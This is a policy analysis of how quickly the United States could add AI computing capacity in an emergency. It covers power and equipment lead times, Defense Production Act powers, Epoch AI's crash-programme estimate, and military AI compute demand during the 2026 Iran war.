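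Part of the wait is for equipment. A gigawatt site needs a substation with several large transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have typically waited two years or more. *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026), a report by the German newswire dpa-AFX, describes some production of turbines and grid equipment as sold out for years. GE Vernova, which makes both, is buying the Trench Group for $9 billion to expand in high-voltage equipment, but the deal won't close until late 2027, and a change of owner doesn't by itself increase output.

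A site that generates its own power has to wait for turbines instead. By the end of September 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts of gas turbines and expected at least 130 by the end of the year (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). EUCI, an energy training company, puts GE Vernova's annual capacity at 20 gigawatts, rising to 30 in 2030. The backlog equals about six years of output at current capacity. In the second quarter, the company shipped 3 gigawatts and signed up another 20. By July, it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026).

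A government with the power to move its orders to the front of the queue could get turbines for a single one-gigawatt emergency site quickly, since a gigawatt is about one month of GE Vernova's shipments at its second-quarter rate. Twenty such sites a year would use all the turbines the company can make, leaving none for ordinary power plants. The turbines would cost little compared with the data centre. In late 2025 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported an estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American orders, or $2.5 billion for a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre with a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion.

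Developers unwilling to wait have bought smaller turbines and engines. For Abilene, Crusoe chose aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. It ordered the first ten in December 2024 and had finished a 360 MW power plant by January 2026, according to Cleanview. For another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer ordered more than 670 piston engines of just under 4 MW each, totalling 2.58 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that land clearing began in August 2025, but that the site had no computing capacity eleven months later. Lead times for these smaller machines have grown as more developers have bought them.

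On-site generation is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive says its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips or its own power plant. The extra $9 billion or so may still be worth paying if it lets the data centre open sooner. The computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion. Assuming it loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes $500 million, so opening 18 months earlier would cover the extra spending.

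Mobile generators are the quickest new source of electricity because they arrive on trailers and need little construction. xAI's two Memphis sites now have about 1.5 gigawatts of their own generating capacity, including 1.3 gigawatts for Colossus 2. But the supply of mobile generators is limited, and a government that wanted many gigawatts would soon be taking generators from oilfields, hospitals and utilities.

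Batteries let a site manage with a weaker power supply. They smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together, and can carry a site through a few hours of shortage. Running a 1-gigawatt site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage. Battery containers are fairly standard and quick to install. At Colossus 2, the battery plant was connected to the building about six months after land clearing began.

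The remaining routes use existing power plants. Berg and Ho suggest requisitioning supply from plants near a large site, such as Comanche Peak, a 2.2-gigawatt nuclear plant 128 miles from Abilene, and Conemaugh, a 1.9-gigawatt plant 32 miles from a planned data centre at Homer City, Pennsylvania. On their figures for each state's generating capacity, 1 gigawatt is about 0.6 per cent of the total in Texas and 2 per cent in Pennsylvania. Although these shares are small, diverting the power would require a transmission line with spare capacity between the plant and the site, and transformers at the site to take the power. Berg and Ho measured the distances by road, so their figures don't show whether such a line exists.

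Curtailment means asking or ordering some users to consume less when the grid is short of power. It can free a lot of capacity because grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours and have power to spare the rest of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a region could supply another gigawatt except during 100 hours a year. A one-gigawatt data centre could open there without a new power plant if it or other large users switched off for those hours, about 1 per cent of the year. The data centre's batteries and backup generators could supply some of the missing power. Cryptocurrency mines and metal smelters are the obvious users to cut first, though in a long war the smelters might be needed to make metal for weapons.

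Existing data centres have some spare power capacity too. Epoch AI estimates that 99 large AI sites have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts and use 60–80 per cent of it on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator could use more of its capacity by installing more servers than its connection can run at full power and capping their consumption at busy times.

### A timetable for a 1-gigawatt site

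A site built on bare land with 1 gigawatt of total power would have about 714 MW for computing if cooling and losses added 40 per cent to the hardware's consumption. That is enough for roughly seven buildings like those at Abilene, together holding 350,000 chips in about 4,900 racks.

The estimates in the table are rough and based on the sites above. In the emergency case, the government approves permits immediately and gives the project first claim on equipment.

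| Task | Normal | Emergency | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 months | 1 month | At once |
| Buildings, up to the roof | 18 months | 9 months | After the permits |
| Cooling, wiring, racks and network | 5 months | 4 months | After the roof |
| Electricity | 48 months | 15 months | At once |
| Chips, mounted in racks | 9 months | 5 months | At once |
| Tests at full power | 1 month | 1 month | After everything else |

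The 48 months for electricity is JLL's average, and the five months between roof and operation is Epoch AI's default when it has no better evidence. The 15-month figure is the least certain. It assumes a mix of small turbines, mobile generators and diverted grid power. Crusoe needed 13 months to build about a third of a gigawatt.

Construction, electricity and chips proceed in parallel, so the slowest of the three sets the date:

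normal = the longest of (6 + 18 + 5), 48 and 9, plus 1 = 49 months

emergency = the longest of (1 + 9 + 4), 15 and 5, plus 1 = 16 months

Electricity is the last thing to be ready in both the normal and emergency cases. Under normal conditions, a developer that already had a grid connection would finish in 30 months, because construction would then be the last step. This is close to Abilene's 29 months and within the two to three years that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives for a very large data centre or power plant. The emergency result is close to what xAI achieved at Colossus 2 without emergency powers, although xAI started with an existing building.

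In the emergency case, electricity takes one month longer than construction, so getting the turbines three months sooner would bring the opening forward by only one month unless the builders also worked faster. The first racks can't go in until about month ten, which leaves time to make the chips from wafers started on the first day, if the government can secure the wafers.

Part of the site could open much earlier. Colossus 2 was running 239 MW after eight months, and an emergency site could do the same if its builders finished one building at a time and moved the generators to whichever building was ready. Using existing industrial buildings would be faster still, particularly closed factories that kept their substations. OpenAI's site at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on the substation of a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. But the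 Lordstown site will probably have no more than 300 MW, so a government would need several such sites to match one large one.

### Local and state resistance

A data centre with its own power plant may need an air permit and a gas pipeline as well as planning approval, which gives opponents more chances to stop it. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site with plans for 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Environmental groups are also trying to slow the federal permits, and Cleanview thinks that could delay the site by years. In New Jersey the cloud company Nebius is building a data centre for Microsoft and has secured 400 megawatts of engines from a Norwegian manufacturer, but Nebius's partner has repeatedly failed to get an air permit. If the state won't treat the plant as a minor source of pollution, the partner will need a major-source permit,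 which would take years.

Towns object as well. Lordstown has banned any further data centres, and Stargate's site in Michigan has met local opposition.

Resistance in Texas affects far more projects. Epoch AI covers 15 large AI sites there, more than in any other state. Texas took only six days to approve Crusoe's power plant at Abilene, but in August 2026 it paused grid approvals for data centres. The pause should mainly delay sites still waiting for a connection, since those that already have one can presumably carry on. It also gives developers another reason to order their own generators, which will lengthen the queues for them.

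A government that overrode such decisions would save time without needing more equipment. It would also impose the noise and exhaust of hundreds of engines on people who had objected to them, and it could expect lawsuits.

### Whether chips or power is the tighter limit

In the executives' statements that CNAS collected, the main complaint moved from power to chips. TSMC's chief executive said in January that his customers had told him to solve the silicon shortage before worrying about anything else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March another OpenAI executive named memory as the bottleneck.

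One reason for the change is that a company without a grid connection can buy jet engines, piston engines or fuel cells to generate power, though at a high price, while one that can't get 3 nanometre wafers has almost no alternative. Another is that sites developers had started in 2024 were opening just as AI chips began to fill TSMC's most advanced production lines.

The limit still depends on what each company secured in advance. SpaceXAI has its own generators, and Elon Musk said in February that the company would take as many chips as its suppliers would provide. Microsoft was still worried mainly about energy in late 2025. A company that has chips but no site can sometimes rent one from a competitor that has a site but no chips. Anthropic, for example, uses part of Colossus 2.

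Power and buildings may also be scarcer than the executives' statements suggest. All five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt by July 2026 were late. CNAS points out that when executives call chips the tightest limit, they are counting on data centres in allied countries. If an emergency confined AI work to the United States, buildings with power could become the tightest limit again.

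Electricity will probably become the main limit again if new fabs keep chip production growing at close to its present rate, although some analysts expect chips to remain the tighter constraint beyond 2026. Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. With production of AI compute more than tripling annually, each year's new chips would still need about twice as much power as the previous year's (3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1). The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven. But GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by only half by 2030.

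## How much can emergency powers speed up construction and production?

Emergency powers are effective at removing delays caused by queues and paperwork. A government can use them to move its own data centre to the front of the line for transformers, cut months from a permit, and let rival companies plan together without fear of antitrust suits. They do much less to raise output at a factory already running at capacity, and American powers give the government little control over the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the scarce parts.

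The main American law for speeding up production in an emergency is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. Its remaining powers let the government require companies to put certain orders first, allocate supplies, finance new capacity, and approve agreements among competitors.

### Priority orders and allocation

An agency with authority under the Defense Production Act can put a rating on a contract, which requires the supplier to accept the order and fill it before unrated work. The supplier must also put the same rating on the parts it buys, so the priority extends to makers of valves and circuit boards several steps down the supply chain. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine, and reserves a higher rating, DX, for a handful of urgent programmes. Suppliers have legal protection if ordinary customers sue over delays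 caused by a rated order.

Allocation, the stronger power, lets the government decide how much of a material, service or facility goes to each use, regardless of contracts. The US government has rarely used it since the 1950s, but did so in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

Giving one buyer priority can delay others. In December 2020, rated orders for Covid-19 vaccines displaced production of Tepezza, a drug for a thyroid disease that can threaten sight, at the contract manufacturer Catalent. Patients had trouble getting the drug for about three months. An AI programme with priority would similarly delay other buyers waiting for chip packaging or gas turbines.

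Ratings also become less effective when too many buyers have them. Early in the Second World War, American agencies issued more top ratings than the metal supply could fill, so a high rating was no longer much help in getting metal. The War Production Board responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which was in full operation by mid-1943. It divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies, which then allocated their shares to their contractors. A government that gave a DX rating to every large AI project would probably end up allocating HBM and advanced wafers in the same way.

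### Finance and voluntary agreements

Title III of the act lets the government make loans and loan guarantees, buy equipment for private plants, and promise to buy output. Purchase promises suit chipmakers that fear a glut of chips. But the budget is small, since Republicans in Congress put $1 billion into the act's fund in July 2025, whereas the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to semiconductor factories.

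Voluntary agreements give competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they plan production together under government supervision. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes how, in June 2026, the president cleared the way for munitions makers to work out shared problems with the Pentagon. A similar agreement could let AI chip designers swap packaging slots or tell one another which parts were running short. But the munitions agreement took nine months to prepare, so one for AI would have to be drafted before the emergency.

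The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that authority lapse in 1953. Berg and Ho rely on the idea that the government could use the act to requisition electricity from power plants near a large AI site, but outright seizure would need another law, such as a section of the Selective Service Act that covers plants refusing orders for the armed forces. The government could probably get much of the same result with rated contracts, allocation and emergency electricity orders.

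### An expiry date in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the act had about a week left to run, under a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September. A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the extensions in the signed version.

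A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its version, which would renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate has not voted on its version. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Another short extension looks more likely than a lapse, and in a real emergency Congress could presumably renew the act within days.

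The stopgap law bars the Pentagon from using the money it provides to start new projects or to raise production rates above those of the previous fiscal year, with some exceptions (Congressional Record, 2026). Even with every power in the act, the Pentagon could therefore still have to ask Congress for money to do anything new.

### Limits abroad and at home

The act binds companies in the United States. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has to accept a rated order, but TSMC's fabs in Taiwan don't, and neither do SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The Pentagon has non-binding supply arrangements with South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other countries, under which each side asks its companies to prioritize the other's orders. The act's finance can support plants in Canada, Britain and Australia as well as the United States, but including those three countries doesn't help much with chips.

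Washington still has some influence over chips made in Taiwan because the buyers are American. It could place a rated order with Nvidia, which would have to use the chips it received from Taiwan to fill the government's order first. It could also press Apple and Nvidia to swap places in TSMC's queue. TSMC would have strong reasons to agree, since it earns roughly three quarters of its revenue from North American customers. These measures would only move finished chips and wafers from one American customer to another. If TSMC's parent company or the Taiwanese government refused to cooperate, Washington could use the Defense Production Act to compel production only at TSMC's Arizona plant, whose dies need advanced packaging that TSMC does mostly in Taiwan.

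The act's reach inside the United States is also in dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drop its bans on military use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which left the dispute unresolved. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to turn down a rated order for something it doesn't normally supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its usual terms. An order for chips or server time that a company already sells would be ordinary under these rules, but an order for a model without its maker's restrictions is much more open to challenge.

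### The April 2026 determinations

Before the government can spend money under the act's finance provisions, the president normally has to determine that a product is essential to national defence and that industry won't supply it in time. On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five such determinations on energy, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, coal and steady "baseload" power plants, natural gas, and petroleum.

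The two determinations that matter most for data centres are the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on the grid, and *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large infrastructure. The grid determination covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. The infrastructure determination is much broader and includes site preparation, engineering, permitting work and early-stage finance. Both authorise the Energy Department to make purchases, purchase commitments and other financial deals. Because Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, he also waived the usual requirements for such spending.

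Neither of the two texts mentions data centres or AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) reports that the coal determination does refer to AI's demand for energy, and that the determinations require nothing of companies. A private data centre's substation could plausibly qualify for support under the grid determination, but the Energy Department would decide.

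At first, no money was attached. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* contrasted this with the Biden administration's use of the act for heat pumps, which came with $250 million and application deadlines. Projects followed from about June, paid for by the $1 billion fund, which is available until September 2027. The table lists the largest. Its refinery figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and the rest come from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

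| Project | Maximum support |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| Refineries, fuel storage and transport | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These add up to $742 million, of which only the $50 million for transmission lines goes to the grid. That project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity over two years, less than a third of what one gigawatt-scale data centre needs. None of the projects is a transformer or turbine factory. Even the whole fund would be small for this purpose, since $1 billion buys 0.4 gigawatts at the $2,500 per kilowatt that Utility Dive reported for American turbine orders.

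In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The October announcements fit his complaint fairly well. Two of them featured Republican congressmen facing challengers, and Vice President Vance announced support for a Texas refinery while campaigning there for a Senate candidate. A fund that spreads its money like this is unlikely to concentrate it on the few parts delaying data centres.

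Physical limits also constrained what the refinery money could do. In CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the energy adviser Tom Kloza said that American refining had no slack, so political will couldn't add production. He thought the act might speed up some expansions, but said that even restarting an idle unit takes months. TSMC's 3 nanometre lines are similarly constrained, and the company has no idle ones to restart.

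### Electricity orders, federal land and permits

Another law, the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run, or a utility to make a temporary connection, during a war or a grid emergency. Orders that conflict with environmental law last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew them. In May 2025 the Energy Department used this power to stop a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, from closing, and it has renewed the order since. In an AI emergency, such orders could keep old plants open and free some electricity within days, but a new site would still need a substation built before it could use that electricity.

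Building on federal land also avoids local zoning rules, which don't apply to Army bases. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Army engineers built secret cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. It proposes building data centres on Army bases, with reservists and National Guard engineers helping in short surges. Electricians and pipefitters would be the useful ones, but many reservists with those skills already work in civilian construction, so calling them up may take workers away from other data centres.

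Building on federal land usually requires a federal environmental review, which a private site may avoid. Senate negotiators presented a bill on 30 September that would limit full reviews to two years and shorter ones to one year, and give opponents 150 days to sue, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Two years is still longer than the 16 months that a gigawatt site might take in an emergency. An emergency programme would need an exemption or sites that have already been reviewed.

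### Three earlier mobilisations

American industry has expanded very quickly in some emergencies and slowly in others. The figures below are monthly output, rounded.

| Product | At the start | Later | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 500 (1940) | 8,000 (1944) | 4 years | 16-fold |
| Ventec's ventilators | a few hundred at most (early 2020) | 6,000 (April–August 2020) | 5 months | at least 10-fold |
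| 155 mm artillery shells | 14,000 (early 2022) | 40,000 (late 2024) | under 3 years | almost 3-fold |

The best-known success is US aircraft production in the Second World War, which rose from an average of about 500 planes a month in 1940 to 1,600 in 1941, 4,000 in 1942, 7,000 in 1943 and 8,000 in 1944. The build-up began a year and a half before Pearl Harbor, with British and French orders and Roosevelt's call in May 1940 for 50,000 planes a year. The country also had millions of unemployed people and a car industry that it could convert to war production. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and used their workers, machine tools and suppliers to make weapons instead.

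Even then, new plants were slow to reach full output. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941 and had finished only a few dozen aircraft by the end of 1942. The plant reached its best rate, more than 400 a month, in 1944. Even with top priority and almost unlimited money, it took about three years to reach full output, similar to a leading-edge fab.

The ventilator programme was quick because almost everything it needed already existed. General Motors (GM) had an electronics plant in Indiana with spare room. Ventec, a small company near Seattle, had an approved design, and GM's purchasing staff found suppliers for its several hundred parts. In April 2020 the government signed a DPA contract for 30,000 ventilators, and the last were ready by the end of August. Many arrived after the first wave of infections had passed and went into storage.

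Output of artillery shells has grown far more slowly, even though shells look simple by comparison. A finished round needs a forged steel body, an explosive filling, a propellant charge and a fuze, and each came from very few plants, some dating from the 1940s. The United States had not made its own TNT since the 1980s, and a new TNT plant ordered in late 2024 isn't due until about 2028. The Army missed its target of 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. Shell makers had kept little spare capacity because the Pentagon had bought few shells for 30 years, and they wanted long contracts before adding capacity.

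The fast programmes converted plants that were making something less urgent and copied a design that already worked. The slow one had to build specialised plants for inputs that only a few firms could make. By these standards, server assembly is quite like making ventilators, since it involves putting bought parts into a box, and adding packaging lines in finished buildings is fairly similar. HBM production somewhat resembles the wartime car industry, because memory makers can convert DRAM lines. Building a new logic fab is like building Willow Run, but with more demanding machinery and no pool of semi-skilled workers to hire.

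AI computing also starts from much faster growth than any of these industries did. American aircraft output more than tripled in a year only once, between 1940 and 1941, from a tiny base, while production of AI compute already more than triples every year. This comparison slightly overstates chips' advantage, because some of the growth in compute comes from better designs, and aircraft output rose faster by weight than by number as factories moved to heavy bombers. Still, mobilisation worked so well in 1942 because industry had been running far below its limits, and the AI supply chain hasn't had that much spare capacity since 2025.

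### Epoch AI's estimate for a crash programme

The most detailed public estimate of what an all-out American programme could achieve comes from Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025. They concluded that such a programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known when they published, and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

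They began with the budget. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, about $122 billion a year in today's economy. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the Apollo figure for three years and assumed that 80 per cent of it would go on hardware. An H100 delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, which implies a price of around $45,000 with its share of the server. They let this improve by 30 per cent a year, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times what the first year buys:

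0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

This is equal to about 17 million H100s. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips would spend 40 per cent of their theoretical speed on useful work, and would calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Their other estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to the end of 2027, takes the American share and adds the hardware already installed. A single project using all of this hardware would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. They put a 100-day run on these chips at around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The same assumptions as before, 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, give 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is much closer to the headline figure. With either figure, the two estimates agree to within a factor of three, which is reasonable for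 a forecast of this kind.

#### The power requirement

The electricity estimate is weaker. Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, and noted that developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation in 2027. They started from the 10.2 kilowatts that a server with eight H100s draws at most, added 10 per cent for cooling and losses, and assumed that chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year. They then multiplied the result by the 40 per cent utilisation.

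This last step treats a chip that does 40 per cent of its theoretical work as if it drew 40 per cent of its maximum power. Utilisation here measures only useful arithmetic, and the rest of the time the chip is mostly moving numbers to and from memory or waiting for other chips, both of which use a good deal of electricity. A typical H100 server draws about 80 per cent of its maximum power during training. At maximum power, the requirement would be 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts, and at 80 per cent it would be about 15.

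Data from an operating site also suggests that Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents is too low. It allows 274 watts for each H100-equivalent, including cooling. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of computing hardware for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 860 watts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 23 gigawatts before cooling. Chips arriving in 2027 will be more efficient, so 15 to 20 gigawatts seems a fair guess. That is close to the combined capacity of the 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks.

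The correction rules out putting the whole project at one site by the end of 2027, but it affects the size of the training run less. With 7.4 gigawatts and chips drawing 80 per cent of their maximum, the project could power half the hardware and complete about 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, or take 200 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹. It could also train at several sites at once. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case for the electricity supply.

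#### What companies are already spending

An Apollo-sized budget no longer looks extraordinary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about as much as Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized programme would spend in three years. Probably more than half of that is for AI, and that share alone is well above the programme's annual budget.

Governments offering extra money would therefore be dealing with suppliers who have already sold their output. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would pay for only about one gigawatt of data centre at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. The request is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass without Democratic votes before they lose control of Congress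 in January.

Berg and Ho caution that a training run so much larger than any before it would need a series of smaller test runs, which take time whatever the budget. They cite the long training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They also left out the effect of such large orders on prices. Their most serious caveat is that a war over Taiwan might prompt the national project, and Nvidia would then be less likely to supply the chips. The estimate of 27 million assumes that Taiwanese fabs work normally until the end of 2027, so it applies to a race in peacetime.

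#### What a state could add

If companies already have the money, the government would contribute by giving their orders priority, speeding up permits and pooling resources. Priority and faster permits would bring an individual project forward, partly by delaying other buyers, but would do little to raise national output of AI chips in the first year.

Pooling existing compute could make a much larger difference to a single project. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute would give the largest project four or five times the compute it has, even with no extra chips or electricity. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so this would put the project about a year ahead. The government could get access to these machines through contracts signed in advance, voluntary agreements or rated orders for computing time.

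The gain would be smaller in practice if the computing were used for a single large training run. The companies own different kinds of chips, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and engineers would have to adapt the training software to each kind and keep the chips synchronized across sites hundreds of miles apart. Running finished models is easier to divide among sites, because each request can go to whichever site has spare capacity.

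## What can commercial and dispersed capacity provide in a crisis?

Commercial machines that are already running are the only large source of compute a government could use within days. An operator can save a model's progress, stop the job and load a different one in a few hours. Even under emergency powers, new chips would take five or six months and a new gigawatt site about 16 months. Companies such as Anthropic and SpaceXAI already share machines in this way. The military would find sharing harder, mainly because much of its most urgent work is secret.

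### How much compute companies and the military have

American companies probably have more than a hundred times as much AI compute as the US military owns. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Including cooling, the New Carlisle data center uses about 1,520 watts for each H100-equivalent, and the Colossus 2 data center uses about 1,030. At those rates, the combined capacity would be enough for 13–20 million H100-equivalents. Some of the sites are abroad, but American companies probably own or rent most of the combined capacity.

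The military's share is harder to estimate, because the Pentagon publishes no count of its AI chips. The US government's largest known machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work, but it belongs to the Energy Department and mostly does nuclear weapons research. If the armed forces owned 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably too high, the commercial total would be at least 130 times larger. The military also rents classified capacity from cloud companies, but outsiders cannot check how much.

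### Demand during the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best evidence so far of how much compute armed forces use in combat. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Maven puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets with image-recognition models, and lets an officer compare the weapons available and order a strike. Language models answer questions about the data and look for patterns in it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before.

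The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the number of users had quadrupled and now exceeded 50,000, and that daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 users, but only by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

The published figures for language models differ by much more. They count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Stanley gave a figure of 894 million tokens a day at a conference in May, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank known as SCSP, put the peak at 20 billion a day, 22 times as many, after a rise of 4,425 per cent.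 Both figures cover the same 38 days of strikes.

The two numbers may measure different things. Stanley was describing "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, and he didn't call his figure a peak. SCSP's percentage implies a starting level of about 440 million tokens a day, so Stanley's figure could be an average or an early reading. Neither Stanley nor SCSP explains how the numbers were measured, and Stanley was arguing for more compute.

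Even the higher figure is small by commercial standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek published data for one day in early 2025, when its models handled about 776 billion tokens on an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At that rate the wartime peak would have needed

20 billion ÷ 776 billion × 1,814 ≈ 47 chips.

The military would need more than this, because DeepSeek's models need unusually little computing power and DeepSeek reused stored results for over half of their input text. Even with ten times as many chips per token, though, the peak would take fewer than 500 chips. Stanley wants to extend AI to three million military and civilian users. If each used as many tokens as the average Maven user did at the peak, about 400,000 a day, the Pentagon would need around 28,000 chips on the same cautious assumption. Colossus 2 has about 40 times that capacity.

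These calculations leave out training and image recognition, which has to process enormous amounts of video. A war with China would also be much larger, and SCSP argues that it would take far more compute than the Pentagon plans to have. Agents could multiply the number of tokens per user, as the 45-fold rise in a few weeks suggests. Still, when Stanley called compute a bottleneck in May, the country had the few hundred or few thousand chips the war required, but the Pentagon was short of chips it could use for secret work.

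### The AI Arsenal request

The Pentagon plans mainly to build its own data centres. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that its 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal programme. The money would pay for several hardened data centres approved for the most sensitive intelligence, and for their first AI chips. At the typical commercial cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 0.67 gigawatts, or two thirds of New Carlisle's capacity. Hardened buildings would cost more, so the actual capacity would be lower.

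Stanley described three sizes of site. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train large models on classified data, next to new power plants on military bases. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to a particular theatre, for example by teaching them to recognise the equipment used there. Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would go to the front and work without an outside connection. Because new infrastructure can take three to five years to build, the Pentagon also plans to use companies' existing capacity in the meantime.

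Congress had not funded the programme by 4 December 2026. The request appears to be part of the $46 billion that the Pentagon sought for AI infrastructure, so it depends on the $350 billion Republican package. One part of it, a $4.2 billion line for buying equipment, has no ordinary funding, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

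The package now has little chance of passing. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reported that Senate Republican leader John Thune called its passage an "open question" on 18 November. A day later Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying it was "not going to happen". By early December it appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. In Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*, a person familiar with the planning said Democrats would probably accept a defence budget of only around $1 trillion.

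Ordinary spending bills are little more likely to provide the money. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested extra funding into the regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* suggests that munitions, missile defence, F-35 jets and drones account for roughly $60 billion of that. This would leave less than $10 billion for everything else, about a third of what AI Arsenal needs.

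On 3 December Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that would carry stopgap funding and perhaps the annual defence policy act (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). But the policy act authorises programmes without funding them, and stopgap laws usually forbid starting new ones. House members also have doubts about the sites, and their defence spending bill calls for scrutiny of data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). AI Arsenal will therefore probably enter 2027 without most of its money.

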